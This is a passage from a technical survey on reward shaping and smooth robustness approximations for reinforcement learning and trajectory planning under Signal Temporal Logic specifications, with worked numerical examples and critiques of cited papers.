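With step-by-step rewards, the learner has to keep track of the lowest or highest margin so far, both to compute the reward and to choose its actions. Nägele and colleagues give a two-step problem in which the first reward is 1 or −1 by chance and the aim is to maximize the lower of the two rewards. The best second action depends on the first reward, because after a −1, gambling on a high second reward cannot raise the minimum above −1. For the obstacle-and-charger task, the learner only needs to track the lowest obstacle margin and the highest charger margin, and each reward is the change in the smaller of the two.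 Nested formulas, such as the one for the patrol task, need a window of past margins. Keeping the full history always works, but the history grows with the length of the run.

Nägele and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated lunar lander in random wind. One learner received a penalty for its top speed during the landing, applied whenever it exceeded its previous maximum. Another received a penalty at each step in proportion to its squared speed. The first consistently achieved a better trade-off between top speed and the ordinary landing reward. Limiting top speed is close to an "always" requirement on speed, and the result supports using the difference reward rather than a sum of step penalties.

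For "always", though, the feedback remains sparse. After the first step, the reward is never positive, and it is zero unless robustness falls below its previous low. After a breach of 0.2 m, the robot can come just as close to the obstacle again without further penalty. Robustness has this property, so an exact decomposition has it too.

Rewarding the running score at every step, instead of the change in it, gives denser feedback but changes the objective. The narrow run would total 1.0 and the wide run 4 × 0.5 − 6 × 0.2 = 0.8, which ranks them correctly. If the breach came one sample later, the wide run would total 1.5 and rank above the narrow run. A later breach lowers the total less because it reduces the reward at fewer steps. Bozkurt and colleagues gave their comparison policies online robustness at every step, so this distortion may have contributed to those policies' poor results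 on the formula with a deadline.

Discounting causes a similar problem for the difference reward. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the same construction in topological data analysis, points out that the terms cancel only when all rewards have equal weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common default, the wide run's return is 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.99^t if the breach comes t steps after the first sample. This exceeds the narrow run's 0.1 once t reaches 56. In a long episode, the learner can therefore get a higher return from a run that starts with a higher margin and breaches later.

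Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced a fix in 1999 called potential-based shaping, which adds intermediate rewards without changing which policies are optimal. The designer chooses a function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) at each step, where γ is the discount factor. The discounted sum of these terms over T steps is γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). If Φ is the robustness of the run so far, the sum equals the discounted terminal reward minus a constant set by the starting state. The learner then gets feedback at every step but has the same objective as with a terminal reward. With γ = 0.99, a robot whose score is stuck at −2.8 receives 0.028 per step for doing nothing, but the intermediate values of Φ cancel in the discounted sum over the full run.

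### Scores for unfinished runs

The difference reward is computed as if the run so far were complete, whereas the robustness interval introduced earlier accounts for how the run may continue. For the obstacle requirement, the upper end of the interval is the lowest margin so far, and the lower end stays at the margin of a collision until the last sample. An "always" requirement can therefore fail early but can succeed only at the end, and the reverse is true of an "eventually" requirement.

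In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (April 2026), Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé use these intervals to trigger transitions in a reward machine. An event occurs when the lower end of an interval rises to a chosen threshold or the upper end falls to a chosen threshold. For example, if the lower end's threshold is just above zero, the event occurs as soon as the formula is certain to hold. The designer assigns a reward to each transition and can run several machines in parallel, combining their rewards in a weighted sum.

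They recommend short formulas for these events, such as "too close to another car for 10 steps", evaluated over the most recent part of the run. The learner can also receive the robustness of such a formula as an extra input. They reserve long formulas, whose intervals stay wide for most of the run, for judging complete episodes.

One of their experiments shows this lingering. A cart had to balance a pole, move left to region A, then move right to region B and stay there. The reward was 1 per step at first, 2 per step after the cart had reached A, and 10 per step in B. The best policy was still to go to B, but some training runs settled on staying near A and collecting 2 per step. The team added a second machine that ended the episode if the cart had stayed left of centre for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200. In STL this is "eventually, from 100 to 200, always, from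 0 to 300, x < 0". This formula can become true at step 400 at the earliest, so ending the episode removes at most the last 100 of its 500 steps. Even so, all ten training runs with the second machine reached a total reward of about 3,000, whereas some without it stayed at around 800.

They also trained an agent to pick up a key and open a door on grids of different sizes. The comparison agent was rewarded only for opening the door. On the 12 × 12 grid, the agent with the reward machine averaged 0.98 out of 1 and took 27 steps, while the comparison agent averaged 0.20 and took 926. The comparison agent scored 0.18 on the smallest grid and 0.97 on the next size up, so its average depends largely on how many of its five training runs happened to find the door. The experiment is better evidence for rewarding the key separately than for using robustness intervals, since "has the key" is simply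 true or false.

Much of the benefit of such machines seems to come from dividing the task into stages, with graded margins as a useful addition. Bozkurt and colleagues also trained a version of their automaton that treated each predicate as true or false. It satisfied the formulas about as often as the graded version, but usually with smaller margins. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) builds reward monitors from a graded form of linear temporal logic. These monitors matched or beat true-or-false ones in every environment, in both task completion and training time.

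### Deadlines as moving targets

Another approach is to replace the time bounds with a target that changes over the run. The learner then needs only its current state and a clock to know how well it is doing. Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap do this in *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*. They use a function g(t), the funnel, that shrinks exponentially:

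g(t) = (g_0 − g_∞)e^(−lt) + g_∞.

The reward at time t is

r_t = ρ_ψ(state) + g(t) − ρ_max,

where ρ_ψ is the robustness of the part of the formula without temporal operators and ρ_max is its highest possible value. The reward is positive when the current margin exceeds ρ_max − g(t). This required margin starts at the worst possible value and rises over time. The designer chooses the rate l so that it reaches zero at a time t*: the start of the window for "always", or any time inside the window for "eventually".

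Suppose the robot starts 3 m from the charger and must be within 0.2 m of it after 8 s. Then ρ_max is 0.2 and g_0 is 3. With g_∞ = 0.1, the rate is l = ln(29)/8 ≈ 0.42. To keep the reward from going negative, the robot must be within 1.35 m after 2 s, 0.64 m after 4 s and 0.2 m after 8 s.

With a single requirement and episodes of equal length, the funnel doesn't change which policy is best. It depends only on time, not on what the robot does, so g(t) adds the same amount to every run's return. The best policy still maximizes the sum of margins, which would again rank the wide run above the narrow one. Saxena and colleagues report that a mobile robot failed to learn a two-stop task when they removed the funnel. Since the funnel didn't change which policy was best, it must have helped the learning process, perhaps by changing the scale of the value estimates. The funnel does affect the objective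 when two requirements apply at the same time, because the reward is then the smaller of two funnel rewards.

The method handles formulas that apply "always", "eventually" or "eventually always" to conditions without temporal operators, and any number of such formulas joined by "and". Saxena and colleagues trained policies with a version of deep Q-learning that takes time as an input, and with TD3 for continuous actions. They tested the method on a pendulum, a cart-pole, a ball-in-cup task, a robot arm and a wheeled robot, including tests on real hardware. Most of the results are plots of individual runs. In the one numerical comparison, a robot had to stay within 1 m of a point for 200 steps. The funnel policy achieved a robustness of 0.938 and the flag method of Venkataraman and colleagues 0.102, after about four hours of training each. Flags do not record margins, so this gap is weak evidence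 of which method satisfies formulas more often. Saxena and colleagues offer no formal guarantee.

A spatiotemporal tube is a moving region in the state space, built so that any run that stays inside it from start to finish satisfies the formula. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap use one in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (September 2026). A separate program computes the tube before training. If the tube is a ball with centre c(t) and radius R(t), the reward is

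r_t = k(R(t) − distance from the state to c(t)),

with k a positive constant. If it is a box, the reward adds up, over the state's dimensions, the distance to the nearer wall, with negative values outside. Unlike the funnel, the tube does change the best policy, because its centre moves and the robot earns most by following it.

The method does its planning when it constructs the tube, which also lets it cover all of STL. In one test, a spacecraft may pass through either of two regions on its way to a goal. The tube fixes one way of satisfying the formula before the learner takes its first action, so the learner only has to track the tube. It does this with soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous actions, and receives the time as an extra input. Training took about an hour for a wheeled robot and 15 minutes each for a cart-pole and the spacecraft. The spacecraft policy stayed within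 its torque limit of 700 Nm, which an existing analytical tube controller exceeded.

A trajectory that stays in the tube is guaranteed to satisfy the specification, but a policy that maximizes the reward may still leave the tube. The reward is still summed over time and, for a box, over dimensions too, so a well-balanced pole can compensate for a badly placed cart. In the cart-pole test, the cart briefly left the tube between 10 and 12 s, when it had to be in a target region, and then recovered. Jagabathula and colleagues regard the recovery as an advantage, since some analytical controllers break down completely at the boundary, but they concede that leaving the tube could cause a collision. They show example trajectories but do not report success rates.

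Meng and colleagues leave the schedule open during training. Their method, Temporal Grounded Policy Optimization (TGPO), first breaks the formula into two kinds of task: reach a region at a particular time, or keep a condition true over an interval. "Eventually A, from a to b" becomes "reach A at time τ", with τ somewhere between a and b. "A until B" becomes "reach B at time τ and keep A true until then". Once every τ has a value, the task is a list of appointments in order. The reward at each step has four parts:

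- 0.5 times the margin of the current subgoal
- a bonus of 20 for completing a subgoal
- a bonus of 20 for completing all of them without breaking a constraint
- a penalty, 3 in most of the environments, at each step after the robot has broken a constraint

At the last step, the reward also includes the robustness of the run. The robot has to be in each region at a fixed step and then gets a new subgoal, which limits lingering. If it is not in the region at that step, the progress counter stops advancing and the run cannot receive the final bonus.

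Good appointment times are hard to guess, so TGPO learns which ones to try. Its critic predicts the return for a given starting state and schedule, and a sampling procedure uses these predictions to propose promising schedules. Training mixes these proposals with random schedules and the best schedules found so far. On the point-robot tasks, random schedules alone gave a success rate of 80%, the critic's proposals alone gave 54%, and the stored schedules alone gave 61%. Combining all three gave 89%. The critic is unreliable early in training, and a learner that relies on it entirely stops exploring.

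Meng and colleagues compared TGPO with five alternatives: a recurrent network with robustness as its reward, an evolutionary search, a method that follows the gradient of robustness, and the history and flag methods from the previous section. They trained every model with seven random seeds on five simulated systems, with ten formulas per system. On the point robot, TGPO succeeded in 87.5% of tests and the history method in 84.1%. The gap was much larger on complex systems. TGPO reached 86.5% on a quadrotor and 61.6% on a four-legged robot, where most of the alternatives stayed below 10%. The alternatives had one advantage, since each made ten attempts per starting state and kept the one with the highest robustness, while TGPO made only one attempt. The flag method could not handle half of the formulas.

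In their ablation on the point robot, most of the gain came from the constraint penalty and the distance term. Adding the constraint penalty to the final robustness raised the success rate from 12% to 47%, and adding the subgoal bonus as well raised it only to 50%. Replacing that bonus with the distance term gave 85%, and the full reward gave 89%. The distance term is a plain sum of margins, the same quantity that ranks the wide run above the narrow one. It does less harm here because it applies to one subgoal at a time, and because a robot that breaks a constraint loses its final bonus and is penalized on every remaining step. Meng and colleagues chose the weights behind this protection by hand, and the penalty differs between environments, from 1.5 for the four-legged robot to 3.5 for a wheeled one.

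## Smooth approximations of the minimum and maximum

Robustness is computed from nested minima and maxima, which have no derivative where margins tie. Many researchers therefore use a smooth, differentiable approximation, with a sharpness parameter β that sets how close it comes to the true value. This helps methods that differentiate robustness, such as trajectory planners, but the case for smoothing is weaker in ordinary reinforcement learning, which never differentiates its reward.

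### Three approximations

The most common choice is log-sum-exp, the formula behind the exponential step rewards of Aksaray and colleagues. Its version for a minimum is

min(a₁, …, a_m) ≈ −(1/β) log(e^(−βa₁) + … + e^(−βa_m))

When β is large, the exponential of the most extreme margin is much larger than the others, and the logarithm turns it back into roughly that margin. The run with an obstacle margin of 0.3 and a charger margin of 0.05 has robustness 0.05. At β = 10, log-sum-exp gives −(1/10) log(e^(−3) + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.042. At β = 1 it gives about −0.53, so a run that satisfies the formula gets a negative score. The sign is correct only for β above about 5.

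The log-sum-exp minimum of m margins never exceeds the true minimum and is at most ln(m)/β below it. The error is largest when all the margins are equal. For two margins, the largest possible error is 0.069 at β = 10 and 0.69 at β = 1.

Another option is the exponentially weighted average, often called softmax or soft-min. It weights each margin a in proportion to e^(βa) for a maximum and e^(−βa) for a minimum. At β = 0 it is the ordinary mean. An average lies between the smallest and largest values, so it underestimates a maximum and overestimates a minimum. For the margins 0.3 and 0.05, the soft-min is 0.069 at β = 10 and 0.16 at β = 1.

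*STLCCP* (Takayama, Hashimoto and Ohtsuka, 2025) uses a third operator, mellowmin, which replaces the sum inside log-sum-exp with a mean. This raises the result by exactly log(m)/β, which turns an underestimate of the minimum into an overestimate. For the same two margins, mellowmin gives 0.11 at β = 10 and 0.17 at β = 1. The corresponding operator for the maximum is called mellowmax.

The table gives the three approximations of a maximum. The weight p_i is e^(βa_i) divided by the sum of all such terms, and M is the weighted average. Negating every margin, applying the same formula, and negating the result gives the approximation of a minimum.

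| Approximation | Value | Error | Derivative with respect to a_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | (1/β) log Σ e^(βa_i) | Too high by up to log(m)/β | p_i |
| Weighted average | M = Σ p_i a_i | Too low by up to log(m)/β | p_i [1 + β(a_i − M)] |
| Mellowmax | (1/β) log((1/m) Σ e^(βa_i)) | Too low by up to log(m)/β | p_i |

*A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, 2020) gives a different bound for the weighted average. With the margins sorted from largest to smallest, the error is at most (a₁ − a_m) / (1 + e^(β(a₁ − a₂))/(m − 1)). This bound is tight when the largest margin is well above the rest, but if the top two tie, it stays at (m − 1)/m of the whole range however large β is. The limit in the table also covers ties. It holds because the weighted average equals log-sum-exp minus 1/β times the entropy of the weights, and the entropy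 of m weights is at most log m.

The three operators share a limit but reach it in different situations. In the two charger runs from the previous section, the robot that always stays 0.3 m away has ten margins of −0.1, and the one that touches the charger once has nine margins of −0.8 and one of 0.2.

| Score at β = 10 | Always 0.3 m away | Touches the charger once |
|---|---|---|
| True maximum | −0.10 | 0.20 |
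| Log-sum-exp | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Weighted average | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Mellowmax | −0.10 | −0.03 |

Log-sum-exp is inaccurate when many margins are nearly equal, while mellowmax is inaccurate when one margin is far from the others. An "eventually" formula is often satisfied by a few good samples among many bad ones, so mellowmax needs a much higher sharpness, β. Takayama and colleagues use β = 1,000 for mellowmax, while β = 10 is enough for log-sum-exp in the same problems.

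### Longer signals and nested formulas

The error grows with the logarithm of the number of samples. The narrow run past the obstacle has ten margins of 0.1. At β = 10, log-sum-exp gives it a score of 0.1 − log(10)/10 = −0.13, although it satisfies the formula. A positive score requires β above 23 for these ten samples, above 46 for 100 samples with the same margin, and above 69 for 1,000. Keeping the error of one operator over m samples within ε requires β = log(m)/ε. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026) uses this setting for its log-sum-exp baseline.

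Approximation errors accumulate when operators are nested. In *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic*, Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023) derive rules for computing an error range for any formula before running the optimizer. Each "and", "or" or temporal operator adds its own error to the worst error among the formulas inside it, so the worst-case total is the largest sum of operator errors along any path from the outermost operator down to a predicate.

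The patrol formula has an outer "always" over eight samples, an "and" over two conditions, and an inner "eventually" over four samples. With log-sum-exp throughout, the two minima can lower the score by up to (log 8 + log 2)/β, and the maximum can raise it by up to (log 4)/β. At β = 10, the smooth score can be as much as 0.28 too low or 0.14 too high. Welikala and colleagues point out that β can differ between levels, which is useful when parts of a formula have margins on different scales.

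### Errors on one side only

The direction of the error matters. For example, the robot that stays 0.3 m from the charger has a log-sum-exp score of 0.13, so a planner that accepts any positive score would accept this run even though the robot never reaches the charger.

Gilpin and colleagues prevent this by using log-sum-exp for every minimum and the weighted average for every maximum, both of which are underestimates. Minima and maxima never decrease when their inputs increase, so underestimating at each level underestimates the whole formula's robustness. A positive smooth score therefore guarantees positive true robustness at any sharpness. Any STL formula can be rewritten so that "not" applies only to predicates, and this must be done first because negation would turn an underestimate into an overestimate.

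A positive smooth score guarantees that a run satisfies the formula, but a run that satisfies it can still have a negative score, as in the example with β = 1. Such cases become rarer as both sharpness parameters increase and the smooth score approaches the true one. An operator that always gives the right sign must lack smoothness or some other useful property.

Welikala and colleagues reverse this pairing, using the weighted average for minima and log-sum-exp for maxima. Any error in the smooth score is then an overestimate, so a negative score guarantees a violation. This suits falsification, in which engineers search for an input that makes a system violate its specification.

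These guarantees matter more when the smooth score is a constraint inside a solver than when the trajectory is already finished, since the exact robustness of a finished trajectory can be checked directly with little computation. *SparseMax-dSTL* (2026) describes a solver that never evaluates the specification itself and accepts a trajectory as soon as the smoothed robustness is nonnegative.

### When improvement lowers the score

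Unlike log-sum-exp and mellowmax, the weighted average M = Σ p_i a_i can decrease when one of the values a_i increases. Its derivative with respect to a_i has two parts: p_i, from the growth of a_i itself, and βp_i(a_i − M), from the growth of its weight at the expense of the others. The sum is p_i [1 + β(a_i − M)], which is negative whenever a_i is more than 1/β below M.

Suppose a robot has charger margins of 0.05 and −0.3 at two samples, and β = 10. The weighted average is 0.040. If the robot comes 10 cm closer to the charger at the worse sample, raising that margin to −0.2, the score drops to 0.031. The score keeps falling until it reaches 0.022, when the lower margin is about −0.08, and then rises to 0.05 when the two margins are equal. The score drops at first because moving closer increases the weight on the lower margin while that margin is still well below the other.

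In a minimum, the same effect can penalize extra safety. For the margins 0.3 and 0.05 at β = 10, the derivative of the soft-min with respect to the obstacle margin is −0.10, so its gradient pushes the robot towards the obstacle. Log-sum-exp and mellowmin have derivatives equal to the weights, which are always positive. (Gilpin and colleagues print the gradient of the log-sum-exp minimum with the signs of the exponents reversed, which would give most weight to the largest margin. Welikala and colleagues give the correct version.)

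### Planning with derivatives

A planner with a model of how a robot moves can adjust the controls to raise the score. By the chain rule, the derivative of the score with respect to the controls is the derivative of the score with respect to the trajectory, multiplied by the derivative of the trajectory with respect to the controls. The smooth operators provide the first factor, and the second requires the robot model to be differentiable.

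The same calculation can train a neural network controller by adjusting the network's weights instead of the controls. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) does this for linear temporal logic by passing derivatives through a differentiable physics simulator.

The true minimum has a derivative almost everywhere, and software can use it. But that derivative is 1 with respect to the worst sample and 0 with respect to all the others, so each update corrects only one moment of the run, and the worst moment may change between updates. Smoothing spreads the correction over several samples.

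The main alternative, mixed-integer programming, finds the best trajectory exactly but becomes very slow on long problems. Takayama and colleagues compared the two approaches on a task in which a robot must visit five groups of targets and avoid an obstacle. With 50 time steps, the exact method took 2,527 seconds and reached a robustness of 0.50. Their method, using log-sum-exp with β = 10, took 16 seconds and averaged 0.44. With 75 steps, their method took 21 seconds, while the exact method had not finished after 7,500 seconds.

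Experiments that compare smooth operators give mixed results. Gilpin and colleagues planned paths for a wheeled robot that had to avoid an obstacle, visit one of two targets and reach a goal in 11 time steps. From random starting points, their smooth minimum and maximum, which both underestimate the true values, achieved an average true robustness of 0.17, compared with −0.12 when log-sum-exp was used for both. However, they set the sharpness β to 1, at which log-sum-exp can overestimate a maximum over 11 steps by up to 2.4, so the comparison is weak evidence of how either method performs at a sensible sharpness.

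Welikala and colleagues tested four combinations of smooth minimum and maximum on four planning problems, with β = 3 and 50 random starts each. The pair of overestimates, which offers no guarantee of satisfaction, had the highest average true robustness on every problem, from 0.32 to 0.62. Using log-sum-exp for both operators gave averages from 0.18 to 0.52. The pair of underestimates guarantees satisfaction when its score is positive, but it averaged −1.35 on the fourth problem, so it usually failed there. The combination that used weighted averages for both operators usually failed there too. Both of these combinations used the weighted average as the maximum, which can push samples away from a target. This may have caused the failures, but Welikala and colleagues did not test it.

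Takayama and colleagues chose mellowmin because, unlike the weighted average, it always curves the same way. Their planner keeps the parts of the problem from "and" and "always" exact and repeatedly replaces the parts from "or" and "eventually" with linear approximations, which works only if the replaced parts have this property. Minima correspond to "or" and "eventually" here because they reverse the sign of robustness. At β = 1,000, mellowmin on its own often led to poor solutions, so they first solved the problem with log-sum-exp at β = 10 and used the result as the starting point for mellowmin. This second stage took about 10 more seconds, guaranteed that the formula held and sometimes reached the best possible robustness of 0.5.

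*Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) avoids approximating the minimum and maximum by rewriting the optimization problem as an equivalent smooth one. It also shows that the error of an earlier smooth underestimate cannot be eliminated in general.

### Choosing the sharpness

When the sharpness β is high, the derivative is close to zero for all but the most extreme margins. For margins of 0.3 and 0.05, the derivative of the log-sum-exp minimum with respect to the larger margin is 0.44 at β = 1, 0.076 at β = 10 and about 10⁻¹¹ at β = 100. At high sharpness, the optimizer therefore behaves much as it would with the true minimum.

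At low sharpness, the worst sample can receive only a small share of the gradient when there are many samples. On the wide run, the obstacle margin is −0.2 at one sample and 0.5 at the others. With β = 10, the violating sample receives 99% of the gradient if there are ten samples, 52% if there are 1,000, and only 10% if there are 10,000, because the small weights on the safe samples add up. Raising β helps, but makes the derivatives elsewhere vanish again.

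SparseMax-dSTL addresses this dilution with a different operator, which chooses weights to maximize the weighted sum of margins minus a parameter γ times a penalty on the squared weights. The solution, called sparsemax, gives zero weight to any margin more than γ below the largest, so these margins do not affect the result however many there are. After a constant correction, the result underestimates the maximum by at most (γ/2)(1 − 1/m), which stays below γ/2 for any signal length. The weight on violating samples also has a lower limit that does not depend on the signal's length. The minimum works the same way with the signs reversed.

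A simpler and more common remedy is to start with a low β, so that many samples contribute to the gradient, and raise it as the solution improves. Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025), in *STLCG++*, describe this as common practice in deep learning. They call β the temperature, although a higher value makes their operators sharper, the opposite of the usual convention. A low β also changes which trajectories score highest. With β = 2, Gilpin and colleagues found that a robot spent several extra steps in its target and goal, because the weighted average was close to a mean and rewarded lingering. They needed β = 10 for a robot that had to pass through a narrow tunnel.

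Changing β on a schedule is riskier in reinforcement learning because it changes the reward during training. The run with margins 0.3 and 0.05 gets a reward of −0.53 at β = 1 and 0.042 at β = 10. A critic trained on the earlier rewards would have to relearn the value of the same behaviour, and any stored rewards would be out of date.

### Software for differentiable robustness

STLCG++ is a pair of libraries, one for PyTorch and one for JAX, that compute robustness and its derivatives. Its predecessor, STLCG, processed the signal backwards one sample at a time and carried a hidden state, as a recurrent neural network does. Each step needed the result of the one before, so processing long signals was slow even on graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast only when they can do many calculations at once.

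STLCG++ uses masking instead, an idea from the transformer networks behind modern language models. To evaluate "eventually, from 1 to 3" at every time step, it

1. copies the whole signal into a table with one column for each starting time
2. overwrites every entry outside that column's window with a very large negative number
3. takes the maximum of all the columns at once.

For the signal 0, 1, 2, …, 7, padded at the end with 7s, the result is 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7. "Always" is computed the same way, but with large positive numbers and a minimum. The method's memory use grows with the square of the signal's length, or with its cube for "until".

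Kapoor and colleagues timed both versions on six formulas and signals of up to 512 steps. On a GPU, masking cut the median computation time by 91–98% in JAX and 78–94% in PyTorch. On a CPU, the reductions were mostly 38–88%. The exception was "until" in JAX, which took about nine times as long with masking, probably because of how JAX allocates memory.

Masking also corrects an error in the recurrent method. Log-sum-exp gives the same answer whether the margins are combined all at once or one by one, but the weighted average does not. At β = 10, the weighted average of 0.2, 0 and 0 is 0.157. Combining them one by one gives 0.150 if the 0.2 comes first and 0.176 if it comes last. The recurrent method therefore distorts the score and its derivatives by an amount that depends on where each margin falls in the signal.

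The library can also smooth the edges of a time window, which lets an optimizer adjust a formula's deadlines as well as the trajectory. In another test, Kapoor and colleagues used the derivative of robustness to steer a diffusion model, a network that generates trajectories by gradually removing noise. The generated trajectories satisfied one formula in 52% of cases and another in 63%.

*GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) defines STL and its smooth robustness in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and generates the code automatically from those definitions. This removes most opportunities for programming mistakes. GradSTL also accepts samples at irregular times, which STLCG++ does not. As it moves from one sample to the next, it subtracts the elapsed time from the formula's time window and checks whether the window now contains zero.

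GradSTL has two theorems verified in Isabelle: the sign of the score is correct in the limit as smoothing goes to zero, and the derivative is correct whenever smoothing is positive. Neither theorem guarantees the correct sign at the smoothing level used in training, and GradSTL's smooth operators are log-sum-exp, which can overestimate a maximum. Even without smoothing, the size of the score can differ from classical robustness. GradSTL converts its time-window checks to numbers and includes them in the same minima and maxima as the margins, so it can end up comparing seconds with metres.

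In the case study, a medical robot must fetch medicine from a cabinet, take it to a patient's bed and return to its dock within 50 seconds, without hitting furniture or exceeding a speed limit. The optimizer adjusted 50 irregularly spaced samples of a planned path for 500 steps, until the path satisfied the formula. It moved these points directly, without a model of the robot's motors or a policy that could react to a disturbance.

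### Rewards without derivatives

In model-free reinforcement learning, the learner has no model of the environment and receives the reward only as a number. A standard way to improve the policy is to estimate the gradient of its expected score as

average over runs of (score of the run) × (gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken).

The policy gradient formula differentiates only the policy, so it holds even when the robustness score has corners or jumps. Methods such as soft actor-critic do differentiate an estimate of future reward, but that estimate comes from their own critic network, which is differentiable whatever the reward looks like. Neither kind of method therefore needs the minimum to be differentiable.

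Smoothing can still help indirectly by changing the shape of the reward. For example, a run with margins 0.3 and 0.05 and a run with margins 0.1 and 0.05 both have robustness 0.05, so the true score does not favor the first run, which is safer. Log-sum-exp with β = 10 scores them 0.042 and 0.003, which rewards the learner for keeping further from the obstacle.

A smooth score can also be less noisy than the exact minimum. If ten equal margins have independent Gaussian noise, the standard deviation of their minimum is 0.59 times that of the noise, and that of their mean is 0.32 times. Log-sum-exp at low sharpness behaves like the mean minus a constant, so its noise is close to the mean's. With a less noisy reward, the learner usually needs fewer runs.

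Smoothing changes the quantity that the learner maximizes. A run with two margins of 0.06 has a higher robustness than a run with margins of 0.3 and 0.05, but log-sum-exp at β = 10 reverses the order, with scores of −0.009 and 0.042. At β = 100 the order is correct, but most of the extra credit for improving the larger margin is gone. The indirect benefits of smoothing and the distortion have the same source, so raising β to remove the distortion also removes the benefits.

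Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, state that smoothed robustness provides a significant speedup in learning. Their method, temporal logic policy search, works with the closely related logic TLTL and falls between the two uses. It does not know how the robot moves, but it does know the formula, so it can differentiate the score with respect to the points of a recorded trajectory. In each iteration it

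1. collects 40 runs of 200 steps with the current policy
2. shifts the points of each run a short distance in the direction that raises the smooth score
3. fits a Gaussian distribution to the shifted runs
4. updates the policy, giving more weight to the original runs that are most probable under that distribution.

The limit on the shift in step 2 is meant to keep the improved runs physically possible, because the calculation doesn't check whether the robot could follow them. Li and colleagues report that training can diverge if β is small or the learning rate is large.

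Temporal logic policy search was tested on a simulated car in two tasks: reaching a goal while avoiding an obstacle, and visiting three goals in order. It was compared with relative entropy policy search, which received the true robustness as a terminal reward. The two methods performed about equally on the easier task, but temporal logic policy search learned faster and better on the harder one.

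This does not show that a smooth reward helps, because the two methods differ in their whole procedure for updating the policy, and only one of them uses the structure of the formula. Isolating the effect of smoothing would require training the same algorithm on both the true and the smoothed score, which Li and colleagues did not do. If anything, their results for different values of β suggest that closeness to the true score mattered more than smoothness, since larger values led to faster convergence and higher true robustness, with diminishing gains.

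One of their theoretical claims is also too strong. They state that, above some finite sharpness β, any trajectory that maximizes the true score also maximizes the smooth one. A counterexample is the minimum of x and 1 − 2x, which is highest at x = 1/3. Its log-sum-exp approximation is highest at x = 1/3 − log(2)/(3β), which approaches 1/3 as β grows but never reaches it. At β = 9, the value they used for their sample trajectories, x is 0.308.

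The smooth score printed for the easier task merges all the exponentials into a single sum, which is valid for nested minima but not for the maximum that "eventually" requires. As printed, the score would reward the car for being in the goal region at every step. If the experiments used that expression, the car was learning a denser task than the formula describes.

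## Why "and" hides progress, and what any replacement must give up

The classical score for "and" is the lowest of the conjuncts' scores, so improving any other conjunct does not change it. In the earlier run that misses the charger by 5 cm, the margins are 0.3 for the obstacle and −0.05 for the charger. If the robot kept 1.5 m from the obstacle instead of 0.8 m, the obstacle margin would rise to 1.0, but the robustness would still be −0.05. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the shadowing problem. They designed another operator for "and" that reduces it, and showed that any operator that does so must lack some other useful property.

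### When shadowing does harm

In this run shadowing hardly matters, because the robot already keeps clear of the obstacle and only needs to get closer to the charger. It matters more when several conjuncts fail. Suppose early in training the robot hits the obstacle and gets no closer than 3 m to the charger, so the margins are −0.5 and −2.8. On the next run it clears the obstacle by 0.3 m but again gets no closer than 3 m to the charger. Both runs score −2.8, so the reward does not favor the second.

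Ties are the worst case. If five conjuncts have the same margin, the minimum rises only when all five rise. If a random change to the policy has an independent 50% chance of improving each conjunct, it will raise the minimum 1 time in 32.

The same thing happens over time, because "always" is an "and" over many samples. "Eventually" has the opposite problem, since a maximum depends only on the best sample. *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (Uzun, Elango and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where this makes a planner fail. A vehicle has to get from (0, 0) to (8, 0) in nine positions, moving at most 1.5 units per step, and at least one position must lie inside a circle. On the initial path, the second position is closest to the circle. With a sharp approximation of the maximum, the optimizer pulls only that position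 towards the circle, but the position can't reach it because it must stay within 1.5 units of the start. The optimizer barely moves the later positions, one of which could have reached the circle, and ends with a path that violates the formula.

### The case for the minimum

The minimum has the advantage that success in one conjunct never makes up for failure in another. The mean of 1.0 and −0.05 is 0.475, so a learner that maximized the mean could score well by staying far from the obstacle and never reaching the charger.

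Using the minimum also focuses the optimizer on the lowest margin. With margins of −0.5 for the obstacle and −2.8 for the charger, the robot can raise the minimum only by approaching the charger, which it has to do anyway. Once the charger margin passes −0.5, the obstacle margin becomes the lowest. Uzun and colleagues show this pattern with five conjuncts and a sharp smooth minimum. The optimizer raised the lowest value until another became the lowest, and all five eventually became positive, but only after many iterations. Shadowing can therefore slow progress on "and" without stopping it.

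Focusing on the worst moments is especially important in long runs. In *SparseMax-∂STL*, Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) consider a robot arm that hands a part to a person and must stay out of the person's reach until it has picked up the part. Crossing that zone for a third of a second violates the formula at fewer than twenty of the hundreds or thousands of samples. As the task grew from 10 s to 80 s, the violating samples' share of the gradient fell from 0.22 to 0.04 with a version of log-sum-exp that never overestimates the minimum, but stayed at 1 with sparsemax, which ignores samples well above the worst.

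### Six properties

When "not" is a change of sign, the operator for "and" determines all the others, so Varnai and Dimarogonas look only for a replacement for "and". They want this operator, written A here, to have six properties.

| Property | Requirement | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | A is at least zero exactly when every margin is | The sign shows whether the run satisfies the formula |
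| Idempotence | A(ρ, …, ρ) = ρ | Repeating a requirement does not change its score |
| Weak smoothness | A is continuous, and so is its gradient wherever one margin alone is the lowest | Gradient methods work well where the formula switches between true and false |
| Shadow-lifting | When all margins have the same nonzero value, A has a positive derivative with respect to each | Partial progress raises the score |
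| Boundedness | A lies between the lowest and highest margins | The score stays in a meaningful range |
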